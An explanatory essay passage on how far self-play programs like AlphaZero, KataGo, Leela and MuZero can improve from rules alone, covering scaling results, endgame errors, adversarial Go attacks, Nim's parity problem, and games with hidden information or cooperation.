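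"Perfect play" in these experiments means an even score against MoHex over 128 games, with each side moving first in half of them. Such a score doesn't show that the networks would find the right move in every position. Jones also says that the smooth improvement could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

He could predict results on larger boards from results on smaller ones, and the predictions quickly became more accurate as he included more sizes. One of his figures is doubtful, though. He says the computation needed to do any better than random play quadruples with each step in board width, but his fitted equations imply that it only roughly doubles.

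Jones then varied how much the networks searched during play. All the earlier games had used search trees of 64 positions. On the 9 × 9 board, he found that a network with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. For example, it needs to examine only about four positions per move to match a network that examines 64. More training cannot reduce the search below a single position.

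Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training. He explains the result by noting that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network on all the positions that may arise. More training is therefore a better use of compute for a program that will play millions of games than for one that will play a single important game.

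### Larger networks that play worse

Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, where the odds of winning grew as a power of the network's size and of the computation used in training. Elo ratings are a logarithm of those odds, so each doubling of size again adds about the same number of points.

In checkers and in Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, strength grew with network size in the same way up to a point, but networks larger than that played worse. Both games converge on a fairly small set of endings, so some late positions are among the most common in training. The larger networks became more accurate on these and less accurate on early positions, which matter more for winning.

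More resources stopped helping these networks because their training had concentrated on the wrong positions, not because they had reached the ceiling that the axiom-ceiling argument predicts. When Neumann and Gros trained Oware networks with different settings, the new networks reached higher ratings under the same rules.

### A cost that depends on the method

Jones's results fit the prediction in the first section for a player limited by search. Strength rises with computation while the rules stay fixed, and on one board size each gain of 500 points takes ten times as much computation as the last. But in the counter game Nim, extra computation helps programs of this kind very little.

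Better methods can greatly reduce the computation needed. David Wu reported in 2019 that KataGo overtook the final version of Facebook's open Go program after 19 days on fewer than thirty graphics processors, whereas Facebook had used thousands for two weeks. Wu estimated that KataGo reduced computation about fiftyfold relative to comparable methods, though part of the reduction came from features designed for Go. In chess, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so the benefit of more search depends on the kind of search.

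The amount of computation a search needs therefore depends on the method, while the rules of chess determine only what there is to find. There must be some minimum that no method can beat, but nobody knows what it is for superhuman chess.

A defender of the axiom-ceiling argument could accept all this and still say that self-improvement must soon stop, because each equal gain takes ten times as much compute, which will exhaust any supply. This argument is better than the original, since a program with a fixed method and fixed hardware would improve more and more slowly, and Jones's figures show how quickly the compute required grows. But it is about limits on compute rather than axioms, and it doesn't place the stopping point at or below human level, which AlphaZero passed in chess within hours. The stopping point also moves whenever someone finds a better method, as Wu did without changing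 the rules of Go. As with tree search, though, people rather than programs found the better methods.

Better methods might eventually make it possible to solve chess too. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time without new technology. They named Othello as the next popular game likely to be solved, and sixteen years later Takizawa solved it with a search he says was far smaller than earlier research had predicted. He speculates that chess may be next, but thinks solving it may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

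## How far superhuman play falls short of perfect play

The rules limit every learner to perfect play. Nobody knows what perfect play looks like over a whole game of chess or Go, so nobody can say how close AlphaZero came to it. But some endgames have exact solutions, as slides from the University of Alberta (2024) point out, and researchers can count a program's mistakes in those. Elsewhere, they can look for evaluations that contradict each other or train an opponent to exploit the program. Outsiders have no access to AlphaZero, so most of this work has used two similar open programs, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo.

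### Endgames with known answers

A tablebase is a computed table of the perfect-play result for every position with few enough pieces. Programmers build it by working backward from positions where the game is over, and public tablebases now cover chess positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used one to study human players, counting a move as a blunder if it worsened the player's perfect-play result, for example by turning a win into a draw. Even the best players in the world sometimes blunder in these simple-looking positions.

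Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, gave Leela much the same test. They took nine types of ending with three or four pieces and used every position in which some legal moves led to a worse result than others. Leela only had to keep the win, not find the quickest one. They tested the network alone and then with a tree search of 400 simulations. A master's thesis by Haque (2021) adds larger searches and a random sample from a five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen. The table combines results from the paper and the thesis for a late, strong network.

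| Simulations per move | Mistakes with three pieces (54,031 positions) | Mistakes with four pieces (20.6 million positions) | Error rate with five pieces (830,716 positions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 (0.009%) | 47,581 (0.23%) | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0 | 714 (0.0035%) | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0 | 249 (0.0012%) | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 89 (0.0004%) | 0.028% |

Training mattered as much as search. A very early network from the same project made mistakes in 10 per cent of the four-piece positions without search, and in 0.4 per cent with 1,600 search simulations. The late network made mistakes in less than 0.4 per cent of them without any search.

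These error rates are probably higher than Leela's would be in a match. AlphaZero ran 1,600 simulations in less than a thirtieth of a second, so a real game allows far more search than this. The first row doesn't describe superhuman play, because a program that used only Leela's network earned ratings above 2600 in fast games on the chess site Lichess, which *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) places clearly below the best human players.

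But endings with so few pieces are the easiest part of chess to search. With 1,600 simulations, the error rate was about 65 times as high for five pieces as for four. The five-piece figure comes from a single type of ending, which may be harder than most, so extending the trend to a board with thirty-two pieces would be rash. Still, there is no reason to think that Leela plays the middlegame as accurately as these endings.

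Haque and colleagues also grouped the positions by distance from checkmate. The network alone made more mistakes at distances that few positions share, even when checkmate was close. This fits the prediction that errors concentrate in positions rarely seen in training, although the researchers did not count how often each type appeared. Search removed the mistakes near checkmate, but some farther away remained.

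More search occasionally made Leela's play worse before improving it. In one position from Haque's thesis, the player with the queen and rook could force a win. Leela picked a winning move using its network alone, and also with searches of up to 36 simulations. With a longer search it switched to a king move that only draws, and it did not settle on a winning move again until about 80,000 simulations. Yet in the position with the longest win in the same ending, 131 single moves from checkmate, it chose a winning first move at once.

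If the axioms of chess set a ceiling on learning well below perfect play, very different programs should make the same mistakes. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two programs' networks without search on seventeen types of ending. Their overall error rates in winning positions were close, at 1.47 per cent for Stockfish and 1.32 per cent for Leela, but the mistakes were in different places. Where each side had a king and a rook, Stockfish missed 1.63 per cent of the wins and Leela only 0.23 per cent. With a queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish missed 0.26 per cent and Leela 1.14 per cent. (The researchers set both programs to a rating of 2850, so neither was at full strength.)

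Some endings in Go have exact solutions too. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into small separate battles. A solver works out each battle exactly and combines the results. Twenty-two of the puzzles come from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, and White can win all of them by half a point. KataGo's strong network found a winning move 58 per cent of the time on its own and 74 per cent with 100 simulations. As the researchers raised the limit on simulations towards 102,400, its success rate rose and then fell, and it still failed to solve several of the puzzles.

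In one puzzle, KataGo rated winning and losing moves about equally high, so its choice was largely a matter of chance. On an easier set of positions, in which it started with a won game, KataGo kept the win against the exact solver 90.8 per cent of the time. Half a point is the smallest possible margin, and the errors that lose these puzzles would rarely decide an ordinary game. The results still show that a program far stronger than any human can lose a won game when few moves remain in dispute.

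### A mate that Leela missed

In 1987, the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed a chess puzzle to other players at a tournament in Brussels. Several leading grandmasters failed to solve it, but the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it during a break in the park. The puzzle's composer, Gijs van Breukelen, had overlooked an escape for Black. In a corrected version, White can force checkmate in fifteen moves.

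In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave the corrected puzzle to Leela, which had not found the mate after examining 60 million positions. The solution begins with a knight check, and two moves later White gives up the knight even though Black is already ahead in material. Leela's network gave the first move a probability of 7.4 per cent and gave 15.8 per cent to another knight move that captures a pawn. Leela spent 92.5 per cent of its search on the capture and far less on the correct move, because the correct move looks bad until the search reaches checkmate.

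Once the researchers played the correct first move for it, Leela found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions. In its original search, Leela had already examined about 4.4 million positions after that move, so it may have been close to finding the mate. Stockfish found the mate in 24 minutes on an ordinary Intel processor. Its alpha-beta search also puts off unpromising moves, but it returns to them systematically as it searches deeper.

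A composer designs a puzzle so that natural moves fail, so one such position is weak evidence of how often Leela makes mistakes in games. But it does show that a superhuman player can miss a win that a person has found.

### Evaluations that contradict each other

Tablebases only cover positions with up to seven pieces, and most positions in a chess game have more. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, detected errors without knowing the right answer by looking for pairs of positions that must have the same result under perfect play. If a program evaluates the two positions very differently, at least one of its evaluations is wrong.

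When a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the result. Rotating the board can't change it either if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. The researchers tested Leela against four facts like these, using 400 simulations per position. Leela's evaluations, like AlphaZero's, run from −1 to +1.

| Change that should not affect the result | Positions tested | Evaluations differ by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
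|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

The second test needs some tolerance, because a sound estimate may shift a little as the game moves closer to its end. But some of the differences were very large. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero because White could now threaten a mating attack.

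More search helped, but slowly. Running eight times as many simulations cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. In the rotation test, the researchers found up to nine times as many failures when they used mutation and selection to find positions that produced inconsistencies, instead of generating positions at random. The failure percentages therefore depend heavily on which positions are tested. They also leave out every case in which Leela makes the same mistake about both positions.

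A program can misjudge a position and still choose the right move. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), AlphaZero-style programs learned to play noughts and crosses optimally. The game is small enough that the researchers could check the network on every legal position, and the network misjudged some that it had rarely or never visited. In a few, it confidently predicted a loss for the player who could win. These errors do no harm unless someone steers the game towards those positions.

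### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to do that to KataGo. The program, which they call an adversary, learned by a version of AlphaZero's method with two changes. First, it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves. Second, it used KataGo's network during its tree search to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but not see the weights.

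The adversary started from random weights and would initially have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained it against an early version of KataGo without search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they matched it against a later version or let KataGo search more.

Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting how the game ends. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, a few stray enemy stones spoil a player's territory unless the player captures them first. KataGo passed without capturing them and lost on points. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and trained a second adversary.

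The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to save the ring in time and loses a large group, and usually the game.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
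|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. Searching about 2,400 times as much reduced its losses to an adversarial program, but it still lost 72 per cent of their games. The adversary was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

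The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts have learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and have used it to consistently beat several superhuman Go programs. Another group trained an adversary against a copy of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, this adversary won 90 per cent of its games when the copy did not search and 65 per cent when the copy used 800 simulations. Such attacks therefore do not depend on KataGo's special features.

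KataGo is still superhuman, but these losses show that a superhuman player can have exploitable weaknesses. In theory, idealised self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program only learns to answer the attacks that its own copies discover. If neither side in its training games knows how to threaten a ring, the program doesn't have to learn how to defend one.

### Attempts at a defence

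The obvious remedy is to train KataGo against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defences.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to remedy the weakness by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions with vulnerable rings. The new networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries by adapting older ones. One won 65 per cent of its games against a network from the end of 2023 that used 4,096 simulations per move. Another won 56 per cent against the stronger network of May 2024, even when that network used 65,536 simulations per move.

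They also found an attack that doesn't use rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from making the capture it needs in return. It makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The adversary using this attack won 91 per cent of its games against the 2023 network at 512 simulations, although the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

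For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo became good at beating the adversaries it had already met, but the adversary from the last round still won 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 simulations. A newly trained adversary, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's training computation, won 81 per cent at 512 simulations, again by attacking a ring.

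The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A convolutional network detects small patterns, so it seemed possible that KataGo's had trouble tracking a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer to professional strength, but it also lost to ring attacks. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only against an opponent with the same strength and habits does little to encourage exploration.

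The defences made attacks on a heavily searching KataGo less reliable and more compute-intensive to train. But the networks seem to have learned about particular rings rather than rings in general. A human player finds a large ring about as easy to defend as a small one, whatever stones are inside. The latest network in these tests is from May 2024, so they don't show whether KataGo's training since then has removed the weakness.

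The rule for capturing stones applies to rings as it does to any other group, so KataGo's trouble with rings cannot come from missing axioms. Too little search is also an unlikely cause, given 10 million simulations per move. Apparently the network has not learned a concept that would make the danger obvious.

### Nim and its solution

The game of Nim separates this problem from the size of Go. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

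Nim has a complete solution, which the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901. Write the size of each heap in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones (and eights and so on for larger heaps). Then count the 1s in each column. The player to move loses, against perfect play, exactly when every column contains an even number of 1s. Suppose the heaps have three, four and five counters:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
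|---|---|---|---|
| 3 counters | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 counters | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 counters | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 (even) | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) |

The twos column is odd, so the player to move can win. She takes two counters from the heap of three, leaving heaps of one, four and five. The fours and ones columns still contain two 1s each and the twos column contains none, so every column is now even.

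Whatever the opponent does next, he changes the size of one heap. At least one binary digit of that heap must change, and this makes at least one column odd. The first player can always repair the damage:

1. She finds the leftmost odd column and picks a heap with a 1 in it.
2. In that heap, she changes the digit in every odd column, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.
3. The leftmost digit that she changes goes from 1 to 0, so the new number is smaller than the old one and she can reach it by removing counters.

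For example, if the opponent takes three counters from the heap of five, he leaves one, four and two, and all three columns are odd. She changes every digit of the heap of four, which is 100 in binary, to get 011, or three. So she takes one counter from that heap and leaves one, three and two. An empty board has no 1s, so its columns are even, and the player who keeps making the columns even takes the last counter.

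Anyone who can count in binary can check this argument in a few minutes and then play perfectly with fifty heaps. The Sprague–Grundy theorem extends it to any finite game in which both players have the same moves and the last to move wins. Each position in such a game behaves like a single Nim heap, whose size is the smallest whole number, counting from zero, that is not the heap size of any position one move away.

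In the game from the first section, where players remove one or two counters from a single heap, heaps of zero, one, two, three and four counters are equivalent to Nim heaps of size 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1, and the pattern repeats. A heap with a multiple of three counters is equivalent to an empty Nim heap, so the player to move loses. With several such heaps, a player can replace each one with its Nim equivalent and use the binary columns.

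### Why parity defeats the learning loop

Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim in *Impartial Games* (2022). Its starting boards had heaps of one, three, five, seven counters and so on, so five heaps held 25 counters. The program could learn to play proficiently with fewer than ten heaps. On larger boards, its policy network was often no better than chance at picking moves, and its value network was often no better than chance at predicting the winner. Changing the training settings made little difference.

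Ten heaps of this kind allow only 2 × 4 × 6 × … × 20 positions, or about 3.7 billion. Chess has more than 10³⁴ times as many, and AlphaZero evaluated about a thousand times as many in its chess training as the ten heaps allow. Zhou and Riis are a university team without DeepMind's hardware, so the comparison is about the difficulty of the games rather than the effort spent on them. An ordinary computer could list the winner of every one of these Nim positions, so the difficulty must lie in something other than size.

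Zhou and Riis blame parity, which is whether a list of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Changing any single digit reverses the answer, so a learner that overlooks one digit knows nothing about the answer. The same problem arises if a player can see two heaps, each with at most seven counters, while a third, hidden heap is equally likely to have any size from zero to seven. Whatever the visible heaps are, exactly one of the eight possible sizes makes the position a loss, so seeing the two heaps does not help her judge who is winning.

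Chess and Go, unlike parity, offer rough clues. Someone who can see only half of a chessboard, and finds White a queen ahead there, can make a good guess about the whole position. A network can start with clues like this and refine them, since each small adjustment makes its predictions slightly better. With parity, a network that has part of the rule right may predict no better than one that has learned nothing.

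The learning loop makes the problem worse because the first training games are almost random. In chess, the results of these games are still informative on average, because the side with an extra queen wins more often even between beginners. In Nim, a single random move can undo a winning position, so when many random moves remain, the result is close to a coin toss. In earlier work, Zhou and Riis found that even a modest share of wrong answers in the training data can reduce a network's performance on parity to chance level.

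When few counters remain in Nim, the tree search can reach the end of the game and find the right moves. These results spread back to earlier positions, as they do in chess, only if the network can apply what it has learned to slightly larger positions. In Nim, that requires the parity rule. Without it, the network has to memorise positions one by one, and adding a tenth heap of 19 counters multiplies the number of positions by twenty. Once the network's predictions are no better than chance, they give the search no useful guidance, and the moves it produces are hardly worth training the network on.

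Some of this difficulty may also occur in chess. Zhou and Riis describe chess positions where the best move depends on parity and Leela has trouble finding it. The tree search usually makes up for such gaps in the network.

### Whether a different learner would find the rule

Nim is hard only for this kind of learner, and others would do better. A network would have almost nothing left to learn if its programmers gave it the parity of each binary column as an input. Bouton found the rule by thinking about the game, and a program that tested short formulas against a table of small Nim positions might well find it too, because the rule is so short.

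Neural networks can represent parity. Zhou and Riis cite networks with hand-set weights that compute it perfectly. Learning it from examples is difficult, however. Recurrent networks, which read the digits one at a time, can lose track after a tiny error in memory. Theory suggests that standard transformers fail once the list is long enough. One network that can vary the amount of computation it uses reached nearly perfect accuracy, but not on lists longer than those it had trained on.

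The reply counts against the axiom-ceiling argument, because if another learner can find the rule from the same description of Nim, the description did not stop the first one. But Nim also shows that the amount of search is not AlphaZero's only limit. The rule is short, its proof takes a paragraph, and using it needs almost no computation, yet more search of the kind AlphaZero does barely brings AlphaZero closer to it. How hard it is to find a consequence of the rules of a game depends on which patterns the learner can easily pick up.

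A defender of the argument could therefore retreat to the claim that a machine stops improving when it reaches the blind spots of its own way of learning. This is plausible for AlphaZero, which can't redesign its network or switch to formulas, but it does not hold for closed systems in general. A closed system could start with several kinds of learner and compare their results without new facts about Nim. It would still have blind spots, since no practical learner is likely to find everything its assumptions imply, but different learners will miss different things, as Stockfish and Leela do in their endgames.

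## What the perfect simulator and the closed world contribute

Chess, shogi and Go suit AlphaZero's method unusually well. Their rules settle every fact about them, and they also share five features that most problems lack:

- A short program can work out exactly what any move leads to, almost instantly.
- A player can take back moves while searching, and start new games for nothing.
- Every finished game has a certain result.
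- Both players see the whole board.
- There are only two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss.

AlphaZero's success may depend on any of these features. Researchers have since built programs for settings that lack one or more of them, and some features have turned out to matter much more than others.

### Planning without the rules

DeepMind's later program MuZero searches without consulting the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator inside the search with a network that learns to predict what each move leads to. It has three parts:

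s⁰ = h(o)

(r, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(p, v) = f(sᵏ)

Here o is what the program has observed, such as the latest board positions. The function h turns this into s⁰, a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible move a, g returns the next hidden state and r, any points the move scores immediately. The function f, like AlphaZero's network, returns move probabilities p and a value v. The tree search is much the same as AlphaZero's, except that g supplies the next state.

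To train the network, MuZero picks a position from a recorded game and runs its model through the next five moves the players made. It then adjusts the weights so that the predictions come closer to the search probabilities, the points and the result from that game. This procedure does not require a hidden state to describe the board.

The heap of counters from the first section shows how a model can leave out most of a game and still support good play. Suppose the hidden state is only the remainder when the number of counters is divided by three, and that each counter taken lowers it by one, with 0 going back to 2. With seven counters, the hidden state is 1. Taking one counter changes it to 0, which the model values as a loss for the next player, so the model's values lead to the correct move. The model's values always match perfect play, even though seven counters and four have the same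 hidden state and the model would continue the game after the last counter was taken.

Researchers call a model like this value-equivalent. The definition uses the expected reward for the next step plus the value of the state that follows:

(TV)(s) = E[r + γ · V(s′)]

V is a function that gives each state a value, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount on later rewards (1 in board games). Two models are value-equivalent, for a chosen set of ways to play and a chosen set of value functions, if they always agree on this quantity. They may disagree about other ways of playing. For example, if both players take counters at random, the player to move always wins with one counter left but wins only 62.5 per cent of the time with four. The remainder model gives these two positions the same hidden state, so it cannot value both correctly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)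 makes the general point that a small model may be good enough for a restricted set of strategies even if it could not reproduce the environment.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and in Go it did slightly better with a smaller network. It had trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, but when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to ten seconds in Go, searching with the learned model still worked as well as searching with the true rules.

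It also learned 57 Atari video games from screen pixels, and beat the previous best program in 42 of them. Its median score, measured as the gain over random play, was about twenty times that of human testers. Searching with more than about 100 simulations did not improve its play further, presumably because its model of these games was less accurate than its model of Go.

Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero works without any knowledge of the rules, but their appendix shows that it still received information from a program that applied the true rules. The program returned the correct new position after each real move and the correct result after each finished game. It also supplied a list of the legal moves in the current position. Deeper in the search tree, MuZero had no such list, and its network quickly learned not to suggest moves that never occur. Because the designers knew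 the rules of chess, they gave MuZero the last 100 positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly.

The rules were not among MuZero's starting assumptions, and it learned about them by observing games, so it is not a closed system in the sense of the axiom-ceiling argument. Its results show that a program can do without a perfect simulator in its search, at least in board games, if it can still play as many real games as it needs.

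### Search in a model that may be wrong

Unlike a search through the rules of chess, a search through a learned model can reach false conclusions, because it finds consequences of the model rather than of the rules. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how far MuZero's model can be trusted on three small tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. The researchers trained 30 copies of MuZero on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout.

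The models predicted rewards almost perfectly over very short horizons. Their errors grew with the number of steps, even when MuZero followed its usual play, and were larger for action sequences that MuZero seldom chose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training also badly misjudged the better strategies that the same program learned later. He and colleagues point out that searching deeper in a model will not find a strong strategy if the model does not rate it as strong.

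They then tested how much the search itself could achieve. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model and ran the search with and without the network's move probabilities to guide it.

| Task | Unguided search in the learned model | Search guided by the network's move probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Worked to some degree, but much worse than with the true rules | Somewhat better than the network alone |
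| Landing a spacecraft | Failed completely | Somewhat better than the network alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the network alone |

In AlphaZero the move probabilities save time. In MuZero they also keep the search close to familiar play, where the model is most accurate. This may help explain why MuZero could search for a hundred times longer in Go without the search going wrong, since the move probabilities were still guiding it. The tests without a value network are also harsher than normal use. With its full search, MuZero played much better than its network alone in all three tasks.

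Still, a search with an exact simulator and unlimited time would correct every mistake in the network, and He et al. note that such a program would not need to play any games first. MuZero, which searches a learned model, would keep the model's mistakes however long it searched, and it has to play real games to find them. KataGo's losses to ring attacks show that a program can fail in unfamiliar positions even when it has the exact rules, and a learned model adds a second source of error.

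### When experience is expensive

MuZero used 20 billion frames of play for each Atari game. At the normal speed of 60 frames a second, that is more than ten years of play, although training took only 12 hours because the games were simulated. A second version learned more from each game by repeatedly searching its old recordings with the latest network. It used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was still about seven times the human score.

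Bratko (2018), in *AlphaZero*, makes a similar comparison for chess. He estimates from the published training curves that AlphaZero had played about 6.9 million games by the time it matched the best humans. A standard database of practically all the important games people have played held 7.1 million. Bratko concedes that the comparison is crude and that the match may be a coincidence. Still, the comparison suggests that AlphaZero was not especially good at learning from few games, but could play millions of them in an hour and a half.

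Few real tasks allow that. Bratko describes a tracked robot for which nobody had an accurate enough simulation, so its programmers had to run every trial on the machine itself, and time and wear limited how many they could do. In medicine, researchers studying a disease have to wait for patients who have it. Bratko recommends methods that make up for scarce data with prior knowledge, such as the known laws of physics. AlphaZero takes the opposite approach, discarding human knowledge because it can generate new games so easily.

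Uncertain results are probably a worse problem than slow ones. Wang, Li and colleagues' language model could not have learned which of its answers were wrong through more rounds of training on them. Genewein's Google DeepMind essay *What comes after AGI?* (2026) discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. According to a Russian summary, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), he gives AlphaZero as an example of a system that improved through its own experience. A Romanian summary, Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență*, reports his warning that such processes can stall when evaluation is not reliable enough. Outside games, proof checkers and programs that run code can supply reliable results in some fields, but most fields have nothing like them.

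### Hidden pieces

When players cannot see everything, a position no longer has a single best move that a search could find and a network could copy. In rock, paper, scissors, perfect play means choosing each option a third of the time, and any fixed choice loses to an opponent who notices it. A program that always learns the best reply to its latest version cycles endlessly through rock, paper and scissors. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that their method does not directly address such games.

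Stratego is a much larger example. Each player arranges an army on a board and tries to capture the other's flag without knowing which enemy piece is which. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of 10⁵³⁵ possible states. DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the game by self-play, without human games or tree search. To prevent the endless cycling, its training penalises departures from a reference strategy until play settles. The settled strategy then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

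DeepNash beat the existing Stratego programs in nearly every match and ranked third among the human players on the website Gravon. In comments that accompany *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the former world champion Vincent de Boer says that its level surprised him and that he had never before come across a program close to beating an experienced player. Third place is not superhuman, but in November 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a self-play program that was far stronger than the best human players and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Their program also searched during play, so search can help in games with hidden information too.

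Large real-time games are harder still, because players act continuously and have an enormous choice of actions. In StarCraft II, a war game, much of the map is also hidden. DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned the game by imitating people, using nearly a million human games, rather than starting from the rules alone. It then improved by playing against versions of itself. In 2019 it was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. DeepMind also kept AlphaStar's play close to human strategies during self-play, and found that it did much worse without the human data.

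AlphaStar's use of human examples does not prove that real-time war games with hidden information require them. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play a simpler game of this kind, with winning or losing as its only reward. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on a public site, and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

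A system can evidently learn from self-play alone even when a game has hidden information and runs in real time. But Straka and colleagues still had an exact simulator, which produces more than 40 million frames a second on a single graphics processor, or about 3.5 trillion a day.

### Games with partners

According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), self-play can in principle solve any finite game between two players with strictly opposed interests, given enough computing power and memory. This guarantee does not hold in games where players need to cooperate, even with unlimited computation.

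For example, in one very simple game, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep to the left or to the right. They both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they collide. Two copies of a program that learn by self-play will settle on one side and score 1 every time. But if the program settles on the right and then meets drivers who keep to the left, it will score 0 every time. The rules make both conventions equally good, so the program has made no error in reasoning. It lacks one bit of information that the rules do not contain, which is the convention people use.

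Language is the same kind of convention, so a program that invented its own signals for a cooperative game would almost certainly not invent English.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the powers of Europe and move at the same time. An army can support another player's attack, so everyone needs allies, at least for a while. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, a program that learned only from self-play. DORA became superhuman at a two-player version, so the huge number of possible moves did not prevent superhuman play.

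In the full game, a single program trained on human games lost badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA did no better than average against six human-trained programs. DORA had found a way of playing that works well among its own copies but does not fit human conventions. Self-play did produce superhuman programs for six-player poker, perhaps because poker leaves so little room for cooperation.

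The 2022 work on Diplomacy kept self-play but penalised the program for choosing moves that were unlikely under a model of human play. Two versions of the program entered a tournament of 200 games with people of varied strength, including experts, and came first and third in the ratings. The human games used to build the model gave the program information about its partners that it could not have worked out from the rules.

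### Facts that no rules imply

The driving game is a small example of the main objection to using board games as a guide. The rules of chess determine every fact about chess, but facts about the physical and social world have to be observed, because no set of assumptions a learner could start with determines them.

The objection can be put in terms of the data-processing inequality. Let W be the way the world is, A the learner's assumptions, D its observations and Z a conclusion that it computes from A and D. Then

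I(W; Z | A) ≤ I(W; D | A)

Given its assumptions, a learner's conclusions cannot contain more information about the world than its observations do. A learner with no observations gains zero bits, however long it computes. This limit did not matter in chess, because the rules and the position already determine the answer. A learner that knows only that drivers prefer not to collide cannot work out which side of the road they use, but seeing one other car may be enough.

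For some questions about the physical world, the difficulty is search, as it is in chess. The equations of quantum mechanics imply a great deal of chemistry, and chemists often run experiments because the calculation would take too long. But the mass of the electron, a particular patient's allergies and a particular customer's wishes do not follow from any principles a learner could start with.

Astronomy has an example of both. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. He later proposed a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers looked for it for decades without success. Le Verrier had assumed Newton's law of gravity in both calculations, and that law is very slightly wrong in a way that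 shows near the Sun. His reasoning was equally careful both times, and only observation could show that the second prediction was wrong.

The objection is sound, and it means that a closed system cannot learn everything about an open world by thinking. It does not show that such a system would soon stop improving. Astronomers had the data that implied Neptune's existence before anyone did the calculation, and nobody knows how much else could be worked out from existing observations. A machine that can also run experiments is not a closed system. Its progress would depend partly on how fast it can run them, and many experiments cannot be sped up as games can.

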